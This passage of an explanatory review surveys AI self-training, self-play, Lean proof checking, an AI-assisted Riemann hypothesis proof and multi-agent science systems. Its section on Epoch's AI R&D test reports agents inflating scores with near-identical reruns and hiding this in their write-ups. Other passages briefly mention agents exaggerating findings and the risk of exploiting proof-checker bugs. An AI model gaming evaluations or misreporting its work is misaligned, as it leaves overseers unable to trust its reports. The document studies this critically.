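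Some of the convergence might have happened even with a steady supply of human posts, because each model read 10 posts at first and about 100 by the end, and two large random samples from the same store resemble each other more than two small ones. Comparison with a second store that grew with new human posts would show how much of the effect came from the models' writing.

Wang and colleagues also studied a simple mathematical version, in which each model is a weighted mixture of fixed bell curves. Each curve is like an opinion, and its weight is how often that opinion appears in the model's output. At every step, each model shifts its weights towards the mix in the store, and the expected difference between two models shrinks to about 37% of what it was.

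Because the opinions are fixed, no model in this version can come up with a new one. The proof also assumes that the store starts empty, so it leaves out the influence of human posts. It shows that the average difference goes to zero and concludes that the size of the difference does too, which doesn't follow, because a difference that is equally likely to be +0.3 or −0.3 also averages zero. The models did converge in all five simulations, so the claim is probably true. But three models could agree on an even mix of every opinion, so their agreement wouldn't show that any of them had become narrow.

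### R-Zero and answers by majority vote

Developers who train a model on its own answers need some way to decide which answers to reward. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a majority vote and no human-written problems at all. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver, and trained them in turn:

1. The Challenger writes maths problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If a share *p* of the answers match the most common one, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for problems that resemble each other. An even split earns 1, while 90% agreement earns only 0.2.
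2. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 more problems. The software keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree.
3. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct.
4. The Solver trains on these problems and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label.

The table shows results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The score is its average on seven maths tests with real answer keys. Google's Gemini judged the labels.

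| Round | Average test score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. GPT-4o, judging a separate sample of 200 problems per round, rated more of the labels correct, but the share fell in the same way, from 79% to 69% to 63%. One reason is that the problems became harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's problems correctly, but only 47% of the third round's.

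Models of all three sizes eventually got worse, though all stayed above their starting scores. Bad labels can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, while the largest was still improving with fewer than half correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models were also losing diversity or amplifying their own biases, as in model collapse. The similar system in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* also improved at first and then declined.

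A version in which one model both wrote and solved the problems did worse. Its score peaked at 47.3 in the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Sharpening what the model already does

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the early gains as sharpening, meaning that training makes the answers a model already gives most often even more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven out of ten questions. On the other three, it gives one particular wrong answer to each 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time.

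A single attempt is right 51% of the time on average, while a vote over many attempts is right on seven of the ten questions, or 70%. Training on the majority's answers pushes the most common answer to each question towards 100%, so a single attempt is eventually right 70% of the time too. This helps someone who asks only once, but the vote is no more accurate than before, and the model no longer gives the right answers to the other three questions. Before training, ten attempts at one of those questions had a 97% chance of including the right answer.

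Sharpening therefore helps only where a model's confidence is a good guide to correctness. He et al. report that scores rose and then fell with every method they tested that rewards a model for confidence or for agreement among its own answers. When the scores began to fall depended mainly on the starting model. Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

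*When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) notes that even a slight early lead for a wrong answer can grow from round to round. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained a chart-reading model on its own majority answers. The model then did worse on chart types it had not trained on, while its answers there became more consistent. Where the majority was already wrong, notably on scatter plots, the model tended to hold the wrong answer more firmly, though to varying degrees.

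An echo chamber can outlast the conversation if models are trained on the majority's answers. In Shu's debates, a wrong majority persuaded the other models only for the length of one debate, and a new debate could start with the original disagreement. After such training, the models may no longer give the dissenting answer at all.

Some results go beyond sharpening. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model trained on its own consensus solved problems it had previously failed in all 32 attempts. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose by 10 percentage points on one competition test and 16.7 on another. Each test has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to three and five problems, but the model also improved on a third maths test.

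One possible explanation is that sharpening acts on steps as well as final answers. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.2% of attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 60%, the model succeeds in 7.8% of attempts and will probably find the answer within 32 attempts. It would have learned no new facts, but it could derive a result that it had almost never reached before.

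### How much an outside answer key or judge adds

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared self-training with training on true answers. They used puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie, and had models judge their own solutions. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 31.0% before training. The best of four self-training methods raised this to 44.8%, and training on true answers raised it to 53.3%.

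The gap nearly disappeared for a 12-billion-parameter model that criticised and revised its answers over several turns, reaching 52.8%, against 53.6% with true answers. A tiny model barely improved, probably because its judgements were too poor to learn from. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training can bring out hidden ability but doesn't reliably teach a model to solve much harder problems. R-Zero fits this view, because a model that went through R-Zero before training on human-labelled problems scored 51.3, compared with 49.0 for a model trained on the human labels alone.

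In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) kept the improvement going for ten rounds by adding a third model, a Judge, that learns alongside the Challenger and the Solver. The Judge learns to prefer the Solver's answers to the Challenger's, and answers built from solved subproblems to answers written in one go. It doesn't train on its own verdicts.

These preferences are assumptions, and one was wrong at first. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers, those built from subproblems won only 21.1% of the time in the first round, but most of the time from the fourth round onwards. The Solver's answers beat the Challenger's more than 60% of the time in every round.

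Despite its name, J-Zero uses some outside information. Its Judge began as an existing reward model, a program that scores answers, which had already learned from preference data that people helped to select. Even with this Judge frozen, the 4-billion-parameter Solver averaged 52.7 on tests with checkable answers, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero. Letting the Judge learn raised the score to 54.4. About two-thirds of the advantage over R-Zero was therefore present without the Judge learning anything in the loop, and much of that probably came from the human preferences built into the Judge.

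## Proofs and games, where an exact check replaces the outside world

Unlike the answers in J-Zero, a finished game of chess needs no judge with built-in human preferences, because the rules determine who won. With an exact check like that, a system can improve a lot with very little outside input.

### AlphaZero learned from the rules alone

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues, who described it in *Science* in 2018, gave it the rules, a neural network with random weights and a method of searching through possible moves, but no human games. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Training repeats four steps:

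1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it explores hundreds of continuations, mostly those that the network rates highly.
2. The rules determine the result.
3. The network shifts its forecasts towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred.
4. The updated network plays the next games.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a program already stronger than any human player. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

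A much simpler game shows where this knowledge comes from. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose both copies of a program wrongly believe that it is good to be the player to move when three counters are left. They could agree on this forever if they only discussed the position. But when they play it, the player to move must leave one or two counters, and the result contradicts the belief whenever the other player takes all that remain. The program gradually learns that three is a losing number for the player to move. It then learns the same about six, because any move from six lets the opponent leave three. Eventually it always tries to leave a multiple of three, a strategy that nobody taught it but that follows from the rules.

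In self-play, a program plays against a copy that tends to share its mistakes, but the result depends only on the moves and the rules. Schaul treats self-play as a prototype of self-improvement because it provides unlimited experience, with each game labeled with its winner.

However, the rules provide feedback only on games that the program plays. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games without playing Go well in general. KataGo's games against itself had apparently included too few positions like those the opponent created, a failure of what Schaul calls coverage.

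### How a proof checker works

In mathematics, a proof checker provides a similarly exact test. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check, as Taylor explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics that new proofs can build on.

Here is roughly how a checker would handle 2 + 2 = 4. Numbers start from 0, and each one has a next number, so 1 is next(0) and 2 is next(1). Addition has two rules: *a* + 0 = *a*, and *a* + next(*b*) = next(*a* + *b*). The proof is then

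2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4

The checker confirms that each step applies one of the rules or definitions correctly. This requires no understanding of the argument, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the proof seems or whether a famous mathematician or a chatbot wrote it. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether the argument looks right.

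In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small component called the kernel does the final checking. If the kernel is correct, Lean won't accept a false theorem, however unreliable the software or model that wrote the proof.

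The kernel could contain a mistake. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a short burst of bugs turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to, but still wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

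### Schaul's closed system of theorems and lemmas

In Schaul's thought experiment, a closed system containing this kind of checker eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis. Its agent does this by building up a store of lemmas, which are smaller results that help prove larger ones. Schaul expects the agent to learn to break theorems into pieces and to write lemmas useful in many proofs, so that it can prove more and more of the theorems and conjectures it started with.

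The agent earns points only for proving statements in that original collection, so it gains nothing by storing a million trivial lemmas. But depending on what counts as a new proof, it might earn points by proving one easy theorem in a thousand slightly different ways, and Lean would correctly accept them all. Lean checks only that a proof is valid, so somebody still has to design a reward that favours the proofs worth having.

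In principle, a program with no intelligence could find a proof, if one exists, by generating every possible text in order of length and submitting each one to Lean. In practice, there are too many texts to try, since an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of only 50 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The axioms and definitions already determine which proofs exist, so a proof is a derived result and not a new fact about the world, but the result remains unknown until someone or something finds the proof.

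### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, two years after Schaul's paper, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

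For example, the standard estimate for the number of primes below a million is about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 550 at this size. It gives a similar guarantee for numbers so large that nobody could ever count the primes below them.

Apart from a short note, Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it in 175,187 files. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet *L*-functions. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the Riemann hypothesis was proved. They had established four things:

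- The statement was correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same exported proof.
- The code proved that statement and not a similar one, as two independent comparison tools confirmed.
- The proof was valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

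Lean accepts axioms without proof, so code could also pass the check by declaring its conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by listing every axiom the theorems depend on and finding only Lean's three standard ones. Rubinstein (2026) found the same in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein also confirmed a rewritten version of only 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had posted that version on November 25.

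Agreement among several proof checkers is much stronger evidence than agreement among several language models. When all nine models in Kohli's study agreed, they were still wrong on about one question in eleven. Different people wrote the checkers separately, and each checker applies explicit rules. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

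Most mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, but the proof was new. Someone could have guessed "true" in 1859 and been right. But unlike a closed group of models guessing the temperature in Vienna, Alpöge and Claude could establish that the answer was right without looking at anything outside mathematics.

### How much came from people

Levent Alpöge guided Claude in this work, so it was not a case of models talking only among themselves. According to the part of his announcement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge was already trying to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real one. Claude then increasingly took the lead. For instance, the argument needed a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested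 how the length of the chain should grow with the range of numbers under study. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

The project also relied heavily on earlier mathematics. The argument derives from Stepanov's argument for a related problem in a different setting. The code builds directly on Mathlib, and Rubinstein's guide to the proof lists the published results that the proof uses. Some input was very recent, as Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and reaches the generalized hypothesis on November 16. The project was an open system by the definition used here, because new documents and human replies kept arriving.

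The accounts in Mowshowitz and Quanta Magazine describe one person working with Claude. They don't establish whether several copies of the model exchanged ideas. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a model can derive with an expert and an exact checker, but it doesn't show whether a group of models would have found it alone.

Other projects from 2026 came closer. In August, according to Anthropic, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the 41.6% that mathematicians had shown. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 other agents, while the staff did little more than encourage it. The result was new, though it too drew on earlier human research, and Claude later helped to formalise it in Lean. It was also a much smaller achievement. Even a bound of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis,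 because a negligible proportion of the zeros could still lie elsewhere.

Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked in parallel for eleven days, writing intermediate statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The formal proof was new, but it followed a 1995 exposition of a known proof, according to *FLT* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena.

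If the agents shared an error when reviewing one another's statements, they could accept a lemma that didn't mean what its author intended, and Lean wouldn't detect this. Such a lemma could only waste time, because the agents still had to prove the statement that a person had written, and Lean checked every step that led to it.

The largest group worked on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised by Shepherd (2026) in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, about 10,000 agents ran at once in the successful group. They took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean. Different groups tried different versions of the problem, and the coding agent Codex consolidated insights between them. A result about the related Euler equations, found along the way, was fed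 back into the search.

Of these projects, this one comes closest to a large group of models producing something new together. How closed it was is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Alpöge, questioned whether their private Codex sessions had informed OpenAI's work. Some of the group's achievement may also have come from the number of attempts rather than from anything the agents told each other, because a checker can pick out one success from thousands of independent attempts. It would help to know how the same 10,000 agents would have done working separately.

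### Absolute Zero, which sets itself programming tasks

An exact check can also replace the majority vote in self-training. In Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025), a single language model invents programming tasks and solves them. A code executor, which runs the programs, provides the correct answers.

Each task involves a short Python program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. Suppose the program squares a number and adds 1. The model can face three kinds of task:

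- Predict the output for the input 7. The answer is 50.
- Find an input that produces 50. The executor accepts both 7 and −7, because it runs the program on whatever the model suggests.
- Write a program that turns 1 into 2, 2 into 5 and 3 into 10. The executor tests it on further examples that the model hasn't seen.

Before a task enters training, the executor runs the proposed program and discards it if it crashes or gives different results on repeated runs. The model then attempts the task and earns a reward for a correct solution. It also earns a reward for proposing the task, equal to 1 minus the average success rate. If two of eight attempts succeed, this reward is 0.75, and if six succeed, it is 0.25. If all attempts succeed or all fail, it is zero. This pushes the model to propose tasks it can only just solve.

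In R-Zero, the majority's answers became less reliable as the problems got harder. A code executor avoids this problem because it runs the program instead of relying on a vote. If the program returns 50 for the input 7, the executor outputs 50 even when all ten attempts predict 49.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for code. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on maths tests, although the training contained no ordinary maths problems. The model must have either learned a more general skill or become better at using mathematics it already knew.

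The second possibility is quite likely, because the "zero" in the name refers only to the tasks in this last stage of training, and Qwen had already trained on a huge amount of human code and mathematics. A model with random weights would almost never write a working program, so the executor would have nothing to reward. AlphaZero could start from random weights because even random legal moves eventually finish a game and produce a result.

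The gain also grew with model size, from 5.7 points on the overall average with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion, so the method seems to work better when the starting model is more capable. Some of the gain may be the sharpening that He and colleagues describe, but the executor at least ensures that training sharpens the right answers.

### What a checker leaves to people

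A checker can certify the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The code doesn't exclude zero, so the statement it expresses is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

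The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Someone who asks whether such equations ever have solutions but again forgets to exclude zero will get a valid proof that they do.

This matters more as models write more of the code. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw the code beside the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole result. A checker is still well worth having. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean catches.

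Some statements are also very hard for people to check. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, the theorem's statement depended on about 5,600 lines of crucial AI-generated definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem, presumably because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

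A valid proof also doesn't have to explain anything. Lean had accepted the whole proof before mathematicians understood it. An expert told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take Alpöge's note seriously. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide, with the help of several AI models, to try to make the argument readable, but its second version still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

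People also decided that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it would accept a correct proof of the hypothesis just as it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Absolute Zero rewards proposed tasks according to how hard they are for the model, and a pointless task can be very hard. Schaul's agent likewise depends on whoever chose its collection of theorems.

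An exact check can't settle most questions. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Software could check that no guest has two seats and that the bill stays within the budget, but no set of definitions determines whether the guests will enjoy themselves.

Even a question that looks like pure calculation may depend on facts that a checker can't supply. Suppose an engineer gives Lean the premise that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes. Lean can then check a proof that two 15-tonne lorries can safely cross together. If the steel has rusted since it was last measured, the proof will still be valid, but somebody will have to inspect the bridge to find out whether the premise is still true.

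## Agents that check their ideas against the world

An agent that can look up an inspection report or ask somebody to take a measurement might find out whether a bridge has rusted, which a proof checker can't do. In biology, groups of models have proposed drugs and proteins that worked in laboratory tests, and those tests established facts that discussion alone could not. But access to the world doesn't guarantee useful results. In other projects, agents ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and then exaggerated their findings, and agents running a real shop sometimes spent all night congratulating each other on their "eternal transcendence".

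### One check in ten revisions

In the simplest comparison, a single model revises its own work. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash tasks in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. For ten iterations, each model received its own latest answer with an instruction to improve or correct it. In half of the 144 sequences, the model received nothing else. In the other half, it also received an outside check, such as a calculation or the verification of a fact, but only at the third iteration.

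DeVilling mainly measured how much the text changed, using normalised edit distance. This is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the text. Without a check, the average fell from 0.193 in the first two iterations to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, a drop of 55%. The drop was 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. In the sequences with a check, the average rose from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after, and the text kept changing after that.

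Edit distance is weak evidence of whether the answers improved. Changing "The answer is 42" to "The answer is 43" replaces one character out of 16, so the distance is only 0.06, even if the change corrects a mistake. Rewording the whole sentence and keeping the wrong number would score much higher. Accuracy is better evidence, and in arithmetic and coding it stayed level or fell slightly without a check. But DeVilling gives no accuracy figures for the sequences with a check, so we don't know whether the check led to better answers or just different ones.

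The instructions also told the models not to add new information except at the check, and a model that obeys will run out of things to change. Almost any new text might have changed the answers for a while, as unrelated passages briefly did in Kong and colleagues' conversations. A better experiment would compare a real check with an irrelevant passage of the same length and count the right answers.

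DeVilling, an independent researcher working alone, informally studied small, old models and inferred a structural limit on self-correction. That inference goes well beyond the evidence. Only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences met the paper's main criterion for having stalled. Models can also correct some mistakes just by computing for longer, as Chu and Shen found when they gave a model more tokens to decode a table.

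### The Virtual Lab's nanobodies

Swanson and colleagues described a much more ambitious system, the Virtual Lab, in *Nature* in 2025. Its agents work as a research group, which designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One agent acts as the principal investigator, setting the agenda and combining the others' suggestions. Others act as specialists in immunology, biology or machine learning, and a critic looks for errors. The agents settle broad questions in team meetings and work on narrower tasks, such as writing code, in individual meetings. A human researcher gives them high-level feedback.

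The agents put together a pipeline from existing tools, which *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* summarises:

1. The process starts with four known nanobodies.
2. ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, evaluates possible mutations.
3. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how a mutated nanobody and the viral protein fit together.
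4. Rosetta, a program for modelling proteins, refines the predicted structure.
5. A weighted score combines the results and ranks the candidates.

The pipeline produced 92 designs, which scientists then made and tested. The two that stood out were a mutant of the nanobody Nb21, which gained the ability to bind to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and a mutant of Ty1, which gained the ability to bind to JN.1. These two are about 2% of the designs, although gaining a new target is a harder test than binding to anything.

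The result is also good given how many variants are possible. A nanobody has roughly 120 amino acids, and each could change to any of 19 others, so a single nanobody has about a trillion variants with four changes. The Ty1 mutant's listed changes include two at the same position, from valine to phenylalanine and then from phenylalanine to serine, so the pipeline apparently changed one amino acid at a time and could revise its earlier choices.

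The agents' discussion produced the plan, a derived result that included which nanobodies to start from and how to combine the tools. The tools added information about proteins that the discussion did not contain, because ESM had learned from the sequences of real proteins and AlphaFold from experimentally determined structures. Their outputs were still predictions. The new facts came from laboratory tests of whether the nanobodies bound to JN.1, since those results did not depend on what the agents and tools had predicted.

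We can't tell from the two successes how much the meetings helped. One model with the same tools might have suggested much the same pipeline. To find out, researchers could use ablation, removing one part of a system at a time and measuring what changes. They could have a single agent design another 92 nanobodies, make a third batch from random mutations, and test all three batches in the same laboratory. The experiments also came at the end, so the agents had no chance to learn from the failures.

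### Hypotheses in a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist has more elaborate internal debates, and its developers did test some of its parts separately. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (published in *Nature* in 2026), built it from several agents that all use the Gemini 2.0 models:

1. A scientist describes a research goal. The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, some of them through simulated debates between experts.
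2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis, first without outside tools and then with a web search.
3. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. The top-ranked ones meet in debates of several turns.
4. The Evolution agent combines or refines the best hypotheses. Its new versions have to compete with the originals.
5. The Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the software adds them to the other agents' prompts.

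The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points when it wins a comparison and drops points when it loses one. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the comparisons between them.

Across 203 research goals, the system's later hypotheses had higher ratings. This alone shows only that a Gemini judge preferred them. Gottweis and colleagues therefore ran the tournament on the science questions in GPQA, which have known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. The ratings therefore carry some information about correctness, though choosing between answers to an exam question may be easier than choosing between untested explanations.

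Human experts were less impressed than the automated judges. In a blinded comparison on 11 research goals, they ranked the outputs of four AI systems from best (1) to worst (4). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but ranks from 1 to 4 always average 2.5, so its lead over a typical competitor was small. The experts gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

The ablations help separate the effect of discussion from the effect of outside evidence. In one, the Reflection agent reviewed ideas that were already in published papers, so it should have given them low scores for novelty. It gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. A model can't work out whether an idea has already been published by reflecting harder, especially if the paper came out after its training.

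Although search was very useful for another question, it made almost no difference to the agent's judgement of GPQA answers. Gottweis and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Search raised the AUC from 0.643 to 0.651, where guessing gives 0.5.

Internal revision also helped. The Evolution agent raised precision on GPQA from 70.9% to 75.4%, and adding the Meta-review agent's criticisms raised the AUC on a set of research ideas from 0.521, barely better than guessing, to 0.597. These gains don't all come from closed discussion, because the Evolution agent can look up articles while it revises. They also don't directly show which hypotheses will be supported by experiments.

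### From the ranked list to the laboratory

In one project, Co-Scientist looked for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked suggestions for testing, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of the three was binimetinib, which doctors already use for melanoma. An earlier clinical trial had found that the drug had limited benefit on its own in leukaemia patients who had already had a lot of treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in treatment instead.

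Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the ranked list, and one, KIRA6, was active, though its effect depended heavily on the cells used. In one leukaemia line, KIRA6 halved growth at 10 nanomolar, which is promising because the non-leukaemia control cells needed 180. A second line needed 144, only slightly better than the control. The remaining two needed 870 and 1,750, making them less sensitive to the drug than the cells it was supposed to spare.

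The experiment showed that KIRA6 was selective in one of the four cell lines. A discussion between models could have produced a persuasive case for the drug in all four, but the experimental result is much more useful to anyone deciding what to test next. Results for seven drug combinations also differed between cell lines. Five of the combinations worked better than expected in one line and three did in another, but only two did in both.

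Co-Scientist also proposed three targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced fibrosis in organoids, small clusters of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory. One of these drugs, vorinostat, was already approved for cancer.

These are respectable results, but it is hard to know how much the tournament contributed. Experts chose the candidates for testing, so a success could reflect their judgement as well as the system's ranking. In the leukaemia project, writing the prompt took less than an hour and reviewing the output took about three hours. Gottweis and colleagues could estimate the value of the ranking by testing some low-ranked drugs and asking the same experts to choose without Co-Scientist. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, so without such comparisons even a high success rate may be weak evidence that the ranking helped.

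*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis worth testing for a broader scientific discovery. Gottweis and colleagues are fairly careful about this, describing the leukaemia experiments as an initial check and noting that good results in cells don't guarantee that a drug will work in patients. Their system also works from incomplete evidence, because it relies on open-access papers and has little access to the results of failed experiments.

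### What counts as a new hypothesis

The sharpest dispute about novelty concerns Co-Scientist's hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread between bacterial species. These pieces can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had discovered how they reach so many species but had not yet published the result when it gave Co-Scientist the question. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's finding that cf-PICIs use tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

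The answer was unpublished, so Co-Scientist could not have looked it up. But *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the system had been given the group's 2023 paper, which already described these elements taking phage tails. The remaining step was to infer that the tails could come from phages in other species. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces.

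This makes the hypothesis less surprising but still valuable. It is a derived result, because it combines published pieces into an answer that they don't state, and people had needed years of work to reach it. However, the evidence that it was right came from experiments that Penadés's group had already done, not from Co-Scientist. Those experiments are also how everyone could recognise the top-ranked hypothesis as a success. On a question that nobody had investigated, a scientist would still have needed to test the plausible ideas on Co-Scientist's ranked list.

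A fuller version of this process would return the laboratory results to the agents so they could revise their ideas. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, does some of this. Its agents suggest experiments, interpret the data and update their hypotheses. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that evidence for the full cycle is still often anecdotal.

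### Plenty of experiments and no invention

Agents that can run their own experiments may still learn little from them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a better way to train language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The test involved individual agents rather than a conversation, but they had far more opportunity to check their ideas against the world than most of the debating models had.

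Owen and Bye compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Ordinary reinforcement learning on code or maths gives a model only a score for each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that with SDPO, the model also learns from text that describes what went wrong, such as an error message. If a program crashes because it tried to read the eleventh item in a list of ten, the message gives the model much more information than "failed" does.

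On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing baseline. But the method slowed training, and its share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a method does nothing and ten runs differ only by chance, the best of the ten will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. An agent that reports only this run can present luck as progress, even though every measurement is correct. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them.

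Even agents that probably knew of a good idea had trouble using it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Feedback can apparently also lead an agent to reject a good method, because a mistake in the code may make the method look bad.

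One human invention is a small sample, and another might have been easier to rediscover. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two other case studies with a similar outcome. In both, agents handled the engineering but did not produce research that the scientists behind the original projects would accept. The paper also notes that agents have made most of their measured progress on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

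### A real shop with a closed conversation inside it

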